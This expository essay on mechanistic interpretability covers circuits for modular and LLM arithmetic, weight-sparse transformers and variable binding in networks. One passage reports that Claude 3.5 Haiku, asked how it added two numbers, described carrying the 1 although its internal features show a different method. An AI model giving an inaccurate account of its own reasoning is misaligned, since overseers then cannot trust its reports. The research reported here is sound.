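The simplest kind of rule is a skip-gram, which activates an output feature if one feature occurred earlier and another is present now. For example, one feature in the first layer becomes active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier. Two scores determine the rule. One measures how strongly "then" directs attention to "If", and the other how strongly "If" promotes the output feature once it receives attention. When both are positive, Friedman and colleagues predict that the feature will be active.

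Under an absence rule, by contrast, a feature is active only if a certain word is absent, because that word would draw attention away from the text that activates the feature. For example, one feature becomes active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" also occurs, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would probably describe it as "web addresses" and miss this exception. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect for first-layer features by adding copies of the suppressing word to the beginning of texts. The more copies they added, the weaker the feature became.

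They also found a few counting rules, which depend on how often something occurs. For example, one feature in the first layer tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times.

The search for a feature's skip-gram rules started with 10,000 pairs of earlier and current features, ranked by importance. The paper reports that around 100 rules describe a majority of features well, but its main text plots accuracy as curves and gives no cut-off for "well". Accuracy rises with the number of rules, and later layers need more rules yet still score lower.

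The test was also fairly easy. For each feature, it used the 100 texts that activated the feature most strongly and 100 that did not activate it at all, so there were no borderline cases. It also required only deciding whether a feature was active, which is easier than predicting how active it will be. It is also unclear how often the skip-gram rules need exceptions, because the paper variously reports that distracting features accompany over a quarter, over a third and a majority of the features studied.

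Friedman and colleagues assume that a rule needs only one feature at each of its two positions, although a head's attention depends on all the features at both positions at once. They also assume that the features that attract attention are the ones that affect the output. This second assumption fails for a head that attends to the previous word because of its position but whose output depends on the word's meaning.

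The rules' conditions are recognisable words in the first layer, but in later layers they are features that need rules of their own, and no rules describe the MLP blocks in between. The rules' conclusions are also unexplained. A rule can specify that "If" followed by "then" activates a certain feature, but not what the feature stands for or how it affects the model's next word.

The number of rules is another difficulty. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each. At 100 rules per feature, describing just this sample would take 1.44 million rules, over 200 times as many as XCON had in 1987.

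## Whether the circuits found inside networks are algorithms or collections of heuristics

Huang and colleagues suspected that networks which fail on longer inputs rely on heuristics, but they inferred this from the absence of a short program. Other researchers have traced how particular networks reach their answers, which lets them check for heuristics more directly. An algorithm, such as adding with carrying, gives the right answer in every case it is meant for, while a network that relies on heuristics needs many of them to cover the same cases.

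### Adding by rotation

The clearest case of an algorithm is the clock-arithmetic network that Furman cites. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add modulo 113. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 30 gives 17. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP units. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible problems during training and learned to solve nearly all the others.

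On their account, the network places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add a and b, it has to add their angles x and y, which it can do with two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

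sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

A similar identity compares the result with each possible answer c and gives it the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the highest possible. The network adds up the scores from all the circles. If the five circles are weighted equally, the right answer to 100 + 30, which is 17, scores 5, while the wrong answer 18 scores −2.0. A single circle would not separate the answers well. On the circle with k = 14, the wrong answer 9 scores 0.998, but its total over the five circles is only 1.4.

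This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million output scores. Nanda and colleagues also found the identities in the MLP block's output. In the part of that output that should represent the cosine of x + y for k = 14, they measured 44.6 · cos x · cos y − 43.6 · sin x · sin y, which is the first identity multiplied by about 44.

Their interventions support the same reading. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the error, while removing any other frequency did not. Keeping only the components for the five frequencies reduced the error by 70%. When they replaced 433 of the 512 MLP units with simple formulas in sines and cosines, the error rose by 3% and accuracy didn't change.

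For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized the answers instead of using this method. Over the next 8,000, the circles gradually took over on the training problems, but the error on new problems hardly changed. The network suddenly began to solve new problems only afterwards, as the penalty on large weights removed what it had memorized. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. Barez and colleagues report a later explanation of it as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a general one that uses the weights more efficiently. The network's answers to the training problems looked much the same throughout the change from memorization to the algorithm.

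### A different algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In some of the networks, they fixed the attention shares so that the shares did not depend on the input. Both kinds of network placed the numbers on circles, but those with fixed attention took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead of adding their angles.

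A clock face shows why this works. The midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3. On a clock, 7 + 11 also makes 6, and the midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the direction of 9, directly opposite 3. Every pair that adds up to 6 has its midpoint on the line through 3 and 9, so the network can identify the sum by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The areas closest to each line look like slices of a pizza, so Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Pizza. They call the method based on adding angles the Clock.

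The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. If two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The score for an answer c therefore contains an extra factor, which shrinks as the numbers approach opposite sides:

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

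When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention, this formula explained over 99% of the variation in the output scores. The Clock formula explained about 75%, so an incorrect account of how a network works can still explain most of the variation in its output scores.

This network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Each circle is a kind of heuristic, and the network becomes reliable by combining several. Whether a set of parts is an algorithm or a collection of heuristics therefore depends partly on how well some parts work on the inputs where others fail.

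Many researchers hope that what they learn about one network will apply to others. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, and say that if it were false, the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed. The Clock and the Pizza support a weak version of this hypothesis, since both use circles. But small changes to a network's design or random starting weights were enough to switch it from one to the other, and some networks used neither. Researchers have also disagreed about which algorithm networks learn for more general operations of this kind.

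### What language models do when they add

These networks learned only addition. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), Quirke, Neo and Barez studied another such model, which adds six-digit numbers. They worked out its algorithms, copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model mostly on subtraction. The larger model used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction. General language models, by contrast, learn addition from text along with many other skills.

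In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in four such models, chiefly Llama3-8B, which has eight billion weights. They gave it problems such as 226 − 68 and replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from another problem, to see which components changed the answer. The few attention heads that mattered copied the numbers and the operation to the final position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the model then produced the answer. When they held everything outside this circuit at its average activation, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

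About 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, accounted for most of these MLP blocks' effect on the answer. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers is even or falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, many units each raise the score of 158 a little, and no single unit identifies it as the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorize the answers.

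They matched 91% of the important units to a type of heuristic. Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fitted that heuristic by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually lowered accuracy on other problems by less. In another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, heuristics were already the main mechanism when it first did arithmetic well during training. They did not replace an earlier method the way the circles had replaced memorized answers in the clock-arithmetic network.

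People defined the types in advance, and a unit counted as a match if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the type predicted. A larger gap is that a condition such as "the result is between 150 and 180" is defined in terms of the result. It describes what the unit responds to but doesn't explain how the model got from the two numbers to anything that depends on their difference.

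Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, try to fill this gap for sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They studied Llama3.1-8B and two models that Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They report that these models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 36 has the same position as 6, 16 and 26. They call this combination a helix.

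To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on one addition problem and inserted the helix for a different first number. If the inserted number is 36 and the second number is 59, the model's score for the answer 95 should rise. At the best layer, the score for the new answer rose by 7.2 on average. It rose by 8.3 when they inserted the model's complete representation of the new number, and by only 3.1 when they inserted a curve built from powers of the number instead of circles.

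The researchers report that in GPT-J, attention heads move the helices of both numbers to the last position, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into an answer. They then replaced the inputs of about 4,600 MLP units with values calculated from the helices and held all the other units at their averages. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with those units' real inputs.

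Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate its defining step, the calculation that builds the helix for the sum. They suspect that the MLP blocks do this with trigonometric identities, and they say that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the step either. The Pizza algorithm also uses circles, so finding circles is not enough to identify which algorithm a network uses. The helix was a less complete description of numbers in other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

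*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers by solving a separate small sum on each of several circles. For 6 + 8, it computes the answer's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. Together with a rough position on a circle that repeats every 100, these give 14. The model uses the same module to find the month six months after August: it converts August to 8, adds 6 and converts 14 to February. When Goodfire moved the module's output along the circles, the model named a different month. However, Goodfire had to make the circles many times larger than normal for this experiment, and it calls its account incomplete.

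### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. They trained a more readable replacement with 30 million features to approximate the model's activations. They used it to form hypotheses about the model's steps, then tested these by suppressing or swapping features in the original.

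"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model it studied computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

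The feature for 6 and 9 is like an entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums, but the model uses it in many contexts. For example, it is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the publication year, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, and gets 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

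Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had reached 95. It described carrying the 1, as taught in schools, although the features behind its answer were those of the two paths. They explain that the model learns to describe its methods by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add through a separate process. Claude can state the carrying rule, as Quine required of anyone guided by a rule, but it does not use the rule here.

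### Whether these accounts conflict

The studies tested different models in different ways, and their figures measure different things.

| Study | Models | Main intervention | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Replace activations, switch off units | Circuit keeps 96% of performance; 91% of its main units match a heuristic |
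| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Insert values calculated from helices | Calculated values keep about 75% of the performance of real ones |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress or exchange features | Satisfying insight into about a quarter of all prompts tried, not only sums |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | Move the sum along the circles | No overall figure |

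The 96% shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the right components, but not what those components do. The 91% is the share of units that fit a description. Only the 75% measures how well a model works when calculated values replace the real ones, and it leaves a substantial part of the performance unexplained. A comparable replacement in the clock-arithmetic network barely reduced performance.

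The accounts conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. If a unit's input rises and falls as a + b increases, repeating every 10, the unit will be active for sums with a certain last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the circle that repeats every 10, whereas Nikankin and colleagues could class it as a heuristic about the last digit. Claude's two paths also fit both descriptions. They combine an estimate with a table entry. Neither is enough alone, but together they form an orderly procedure that works for many pairs of numbers.

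The main disagreement is about how the computation is organized. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of units that each add a little to the right answers, and they regard circular features as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe successive stages, with a middle stage that represents the sum as a helix, though they allow that a model may use several methods at once. Learning how the MLP blocks produce the sum would help decide between the two accounts.

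We can't tell from the models' mistakes whether they use an algorithm or heuristics. GPT-J gets about a fifth of these sums wrong, which might suggest heuristics, but a network that carried out an algorithm imprecisely would also make mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama3-8B got wrong had, on average, more matching heuristics than those it got right, but their total support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

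All the open models in these studies treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that processes one digit at a time has to combine the digits, so it may well add differently.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

With addition, researchers ask which correct method a network uses, but a network can also make good predictions without learning the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, using the geometry of ellipses, but Newton derived them from a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

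Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on small new datasets and observed how it extended them to new cases, rather than looking for this formula inside it. In a board game, for example, they could give every position a random label, 0 or 1, and have the network learn the labels from a few examples. If the network has learned to keep track of the board, two sequences of moves that lead to the same position should get the same label, and sequences that lead to different positions should often get different labels. The researchers measure both, because a network that always answers 0 would meet the first condition without keeping track of the board.

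In the orbit version of this test, the network showed little tendency to extend the data as Newton's laws would. The researchers also trained it to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit, which it did poorly. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. The resulting law of gravitation was nonsensical, and different samples of solar systems gave different laws. They conclude that the network had acquired piecemeal heuristics instead of one compact law. Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar limitation, tending to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by where the pieces were.

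This is good evidence that predicting orbits did not give the network Newton's law in a form it could readily apply to a new task. It is weaker evidence about how the network predicts orbits, because the force task required further training. The simulated planets do not attract each other, so each follows a simple ellipse, which a network could continue from earlier positions without representing mass or force. Symbolic regression returns a formula whether or not the network uses one, so the odd laws are better evidence that Newton's law is missing than of what the network learned instead.

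### Circuits small enough to read in full

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make circuits easier to read by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. With so few connections, a model has less opportunity to spread one concept over many units. They trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks in which the model has to pick one of two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well with all the other parts held at their average activity. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

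One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether a piece of quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quoted text is about to end, an attention head finds the position where the first unit detected the opening mark and copies the second unit's value from there. This is close to a written rule such as "if the text opened with a double mark, close it with a double mark."

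Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over the text so far. If the average is above a threshold, the circuit classifies the list as nested and predicts two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. The model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted avoids the problem because it divides by the share of the start marker, which also shrinks as the text gets longer.

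A circuit can therefore be understood at every step and still be a heuristic rather than an algorithm, as the bracket circuit is. The researchers predicted from the circuit that it would fail on long lists, so its failure there is also evidence that their description is right.

The circuits are small partly because of a constraint that ordinary training doesn't impose, as with other networks designed for extraction. The method has also worked only on a small scale. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. They found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They have begun to link them to existing ordinary models by translating between the two sets of activations, but these results are preliminary.

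*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which is not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with 70 million weights. Even Pythia-70m is tiny compared with current language models, so it remains unknown how much of a large model researchers could explain this way.

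### Whether many partial rules make a rule system

A language model that adds by heuristics is arguably still a rule system. Davis and King's definition does not require rules to hold without exception, and MYCIN's rules gave each conclusion only a certain strength. The unit in Llama3-8B can also be written as a weighted rule: if the result is between 150 and 180, slightly raise the scores of answers in that range. The residual stream adds up these contributions, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. On this view, Llama3-8B uses about 2,900 weighted rules for each arithmetic operation, fewer than half as many as XCON had in 1987.

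Partial rules in a network can also form chains. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Texas is an intermediate conclusion here, like the conclusion that Olga is a bird. A shortcut from Dallas to Austin also contributes to the answer.

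On the other hand, one can argue that the units don't follow their rules closely enough. MYCIN applied a rule whenever it needed the conclusion and the conditions held. But Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics with low recall, meaning that the units stay inactive for many problems that meet their conditions. The written rules don't explain these exceptions, so a full account would have to go back to the weights, as Smolensky expected. In the knockout experiments, the researchers removed units but did not replace them with the written rules. The case for rules would be more convincing if someone ran the 2,900 rules on their own and got the model's answers, including its mistakes.

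Even if that succeeded, the list would not contain the rule people usually mean when they ask whether a model has learned to add. That rule works for any two numbers, whereas a rule about results between 150 and 180 does not apply to results in the thousands. XCON's designers had to use thousands of partial rules because they had no short general rule for configuring computers. Addition does have a short general rule, and a model that relies on thousands of partial rules has not learned it.

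The computation in trained networks seems to have the general form of symbolic rules, but nobody has yet shown that the written rules are accurate enough to replace that computation. The closest anyone has come is with the clock-arithmetic network, where formulas could replace most of the MLP units with almost no loss in performance. But those formulas consist of sines and cosines, so the best-tested description is also the one least like a list of if-then rules.

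## Whether networks represent variables and apply rules to new cases

The carrying rule works for any two numbers because it contains variables. The benefit of a variable is easiest to see in strings of made-up words, such as "ga ti ga", "li na li" and "wo fe ...". Most people would finish the third with "wo". A list of associations might record that "ga" comes after "ga ti" and "li" after "li na", but it has no entry for "wo fe". The rule "after any x and any y, x comes again" gives "wo", and would work even for a word nobody had used before.

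As with the two adding programs, testing a network on new items or looking inside it can show whether it has learned the rule or memorized the list.

### Marcus's argument about new words

In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues familiarised seven-month-old infants with strings of one form, either ABA, like "ga ti ga", or ABB, like "ga ti ti". They then played strings of both forms made from new words, and the infants responded differently to the two. A neural network they trained on the same data did not extend the pattern to new words. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) explains that the network failed because training never updated the weights for words missing from the training data.

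Gradient descent changes the weight from an input unit in proportion to that unit's activity. If every word has its own input unit, the unit for "wo" is at 0 in every training example, so the weights from it keep their random starting values. The correct value for the "wo" output unit is also 0 in every example, so the network learns never to output "wo".

Marcus made this into a general argument in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He held that standard networks extend a pattern only within their training space, roughly the range of values their units took in training. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers from even examples only, such as 0110 and 1010. Even numbers end in 0, so the network learns to output 0 as the last digit whatever the input. Given 1111, most people would answer 1111, but the network answers 1110.

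The argument depends on how a network encodes its items. If units stand for speech sounds instead of whole words, "wo" activates units already trained on other words, so the network has a better chance of handling it correctly. But binary numbers also share units, and the network still fails on the one digit that never varied in training.

Marcus also assumed that what a network learns about one unit stays in that unit's weights. But an attention head uses the same weights to compare tokens at every position, so in principle it can detect a match between any two tokens.

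The question for language models differs slightly from the one Marcus asked, because nearly every token in a model's vocabulary has occurred in its training text. A "new" case is therefore usually a token from the training text in a new place.

### Attention heads that turn words into variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models two complete examples of ABA or ABB and an unfinished third. They built the examples from random tokens, such as "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe ...", so that no familiar phrase could help. Llama-3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, completed 95% of them correctly. Yang and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages:

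1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the first "iac" and copies its position in the example instead of its identity. This marks the token as an A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the marks from the complete examples to predict that an A comes next.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that fills the A position in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives "ks".

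To test this, they used pairs of prompts in which the same word plays different roles. For instance, the first prompt could contain "ga ti ga" and end with "wo fe", and the second could contain "ti ga ga" and end with "fe wo". The correct answer to both is "wo". The complete examples both end in "ga", but this "ga" is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second.

The researchers then copied activations from the second prompt into the first. If the activations carry only the word, the answer should remain "wo". If they carry the role, the model should follow ABB and answer "fe", which is wrong for both prompts. The copied activations shifted the model towards "fe". The effect appeared in early layers at the last word of each example and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as expected for the first two stages. When the researchers kept the rule and swapped the two words of the unfinished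 example, the effect appeared in later layers, as expected for the third stage.

Yang and colleagues also switched heads off. Removing the heads with the highest scores for any one stage quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost all the model's heads were gone. This is good evidence for the claim about use, at least for one small pair of rules. However, they ran these tests on prompts the model had answered correctly, so the tests don't explain the 5% it got wrong.

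Yang and colleagues extended the study to letter-string puzzles, verbal analogies and 13 models from four families. They found robust evidence of the three stages in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The older GPT-2 models often gave wrong answers and rarely had symbol abstraction heads.

In a presentation of the work, Yang and colleagues add that different tasks may use different heads. A language model may therefore have several mechanisms of the same general kind, each used for some of its tasks, whereas a classical rule system has a single interpreter that substitutes values for the variables in every rule.

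### How training data affects the result

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a similar task, with one complete example before the unfinished one. To measure whether a network had an abstract variable, they calculated its average activation at the third token for ABA prompts, e_A, and for ABB prompts, e_B. In an ABA prompt, they then replaced the activation z at that token, in every layer, with

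z − e_A + e_B

If the network uses the role this activation represents, it should now answer as if the rule were ABB. Li and Webb define the flip rate as the share of prompts on which this happens.

| What they varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Words in the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
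| Rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words that always play the same role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The networks with 100 words and two rules solved new problems correctly, but the swap changed their answers only 5% of the time. A network can therefore handle new combinations of familiar words without the kind of variable that Li and Webb were looking for. When the researchers continued training well past this point, the share of answers changed by the swap rose sharply, a delayed jump similar to grokking.

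Another experiment by Li and Webb comes closer to Marcus's question. In training, half the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. The test reversed the roles, so a word that had always come first now came second. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules failed this test, but networks with larger vocabularies passed it. With enough variety in the training data, the networks learned a rule that applied to words in new roles.

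Li and Webb also trained a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention heads and is much closer to the networks Marcus criticised. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with 20,000 for a transformer. They conclude that the diversity of the data matters more than the design of the network.

This weakens the claim that networks need built-in machinery for variables. It doesn't refute Marcus's original argument, because all the test words had occurred in training and so had trained vectors. A high flip rate shows only that the network represents the rule in a form that an experimenter can swap. Li and Webb's transformers applied the rule by gradually rotating their activations, and did not develop the induction and retrieval heads found in large models. How the multilayer perceptron applies the rule is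 still unknown.

### Following a variable through a program

In programming, a variable is a name that stands for a value, and one variable can refer to another. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights to trace such references. For example, if a program contains the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, the network has to find the value of z by going from z to q, from q to b and from b to 8. Each program had 16 assignments, many of them irrelevant, and the answer was up to four steps away.

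The network went through three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Gave a digit, more or less at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Often gave the number in the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | from 56% to over 99% | Traced the references |

The shortcut in the middle phase worked fairly well because long chains of references tended to start near the top of the program. When the answer was in the first line, the shortcut was right over 90% of the time.

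To see how the final network worked, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, for example from 8 to 3, and copied single activations from the network's run on the changed program into its run on the original. If an activation encoded the number, the network answered 3. In programs where the shortcut failed, the number moved along the chain through successive layers, from the 8 to the b in "q = b" and then to the q in "z = q". They also found separate sets of directions in the activations for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only the number directions had the predicted effect 92% of the time, compared with 87% for the name directions alone.

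The network still used the shortcut when the answer was in the first line. It had also learned a general method, which it used only where the shortcut would fail. Someone could therefore conclude that the network had no variables after examining only the easy programs, or miss the shortcut after examining only the hard ones.

The network's method may also be less general than the written rule "replace each variable with its value until you reach a number", which works for chains of any length. The network used more layers for more steps, and it has only 12 layers. Wu and colleagues trained and tested it on the same 26 variable names and on chains of at most four steps, so we cannot infer from its accuracy how well it would handle longer chains. However, one attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses some components across steps.

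Large language models seem to connect names with values in a more widely shared way. According to Wu and colleagues, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that models attach matching vectors, called binding IDs, to a thing and its attribute. They could move these vectors from one task to another, and the models still used them. Li and Webb found similar vectors in small networks trained on strings such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall".

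### Binding a word to its role

A network that combined words by adding their vectors would represent "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" identically. In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed solving this with a tensor product, which multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding the results.

Suppose that cats = (2, 1) and dogs = (0, 3), while subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, plain addition gives (2, 4) for both sentences. To bind cats to the subject role, we multiply each number for cats by each number for subject. The steps for "cats chase dogs" are:

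- cats as subject: (2×1, 2×1, 1×1, 1×1) = (2, 2, 1, 1)
- dogs as object: (0×1, 0×−1, 3×1, 3×−1) = (0, 0, 3, −3)
- sum: (2, 2, 4, −2)

For "dogs chase cats", the same steps give (2, −2, 4, 2), so the two sentences now differ. We can also recover the words. To find the subject of the first sentence, we multiply each pair of numbers in the sum by (1, 1), add the products and divide by 2:

(2×1 + 2×1)/2 = 2 and (4×1 − 2×1)/2 = 1

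The result, (2, 1), is the vector for "cats". Using (1, −1) instead gives (0, 3), the vector for "dogs". The procedure is the same whichever word is the subject, so the role works like a variable and the word like its value. The same procedure would work for a word that had never been a subject, as long as the word had a vector.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks learn representations of this kind. They trained four types of network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They then fitted a tensor-product formula to each network's internal vectors, replaced the real vectors with the formula's output and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer.

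The best formula gave each letter a role based on its distance from both ends of the list. In 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, it preserved over 99% of the answers on average, and in the remaining one it preserved 97.3%. A formula that ignored order did badly, and so did one that defined a letter's role by its two neighbours, like the Wickelphones in the past-tense network. The neighbour formula had 729 roles to adjust, while the best formula had only 21, so the good fit doesn't come just from having many adjustable numbers.

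*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018) applied the approach to recurrent networks. It reported close approximations for artificial data but warned that the usual ways of training sentence representations might not produce robust structure. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues found good approximations for seven large language models. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the formula preserved all the information that a separate network needed to reconstruct the sentence.

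They also fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. This suggests that the language model binds different nouns to the subject role in the same way. But the model itself had almost certainly read many sentences with "scientist" as the subject, so the result does not show how it treats a word it has never seen in a given role.

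### Tests with new words, symbols and numbers

Behavioural tests can create such cases by inventing words. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many tiny artificial languages. If "dax" meant a red dot, "lug" a blue dot and "lug fep" three blue dots, for example, the network had to work out that "dax fep" meant three red dots. Because the meanings changed from one language to the next, memorising them did not help. The network did about as well as people and made some of the same kinds of error, but in related tests it failed on sequences longer than those it had practised and on new sentence structures.

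Tests of large language models often change the surface of a problem but keep its structure. In a letter-string puzzle, "a b c" changes to "a b d", and the task is to change "i j k" in the same way. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) compares 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models on such puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. A rule about the next item in the list applies to all three, but familiarity with Latin letters helps only with the first. People transferred the skill to the new lists more easily than the models did.

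Researchers at Apple reported a related weakness in 2024, when they replaced the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. The models they tested were less accurate on the altered problems, especially when the numbers changed. This result is hard to interpret, because a model may put the new numbers in the right places and then get a harder calculation wrong. A test of whether models represent variables would need to keep the arithmetic equally difficult.

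Current models may not fail in these ways. The 2026 puzzle study tested Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, all from 2024, and Apple's tests date from around the same time. A few years can make a difference. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the GPT-2 models usually lacked symbol abstraction heads, but the newer families had them.

Success by a current model would not settle the question either. Li and Webb's networks with 100 words also solved new problems before they had a variable that could be swapped. The reversed-role test distinguished networks with such a variable from those without one, because familiar associations led to the wrong answer on that test.

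### Whether approximate binding is symbol processing

A variable in a classical rule works the same way whatever it stands for. The variables that researchers have found in networks only approximate this. In Yang and colleagues' study, symbol abstraction heads produced similar outputs for different words in the same role, but the outputs also retained some information about the particular word.

According to Browning and LeCun, Marcus broadly assumes that reasoning with symbols is all-or-nothing. They give the example of the image generator DALL-E, which sometimes produced a pink beagle or a squirrel in a harness when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel. Marcus takes such errors as evidence that the system does not grasp the structure of the sentence. A defender of the classical view can add that a variable is meant to guarantee that a rule covers every value, including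 new ones. If a mechanism works for most words but depends partly on which words they are, it offers no such guarantee.

Browning and LeCun reply for the connectionist side that symbolic reasoning can come in degrees and that networks can learn it. They regard errors like DALL-E's as obstacles that further progress may overcome. The DALL-E example comes from a 2022 system, so it illustrates the disagreement but cannot show what current image generators do.

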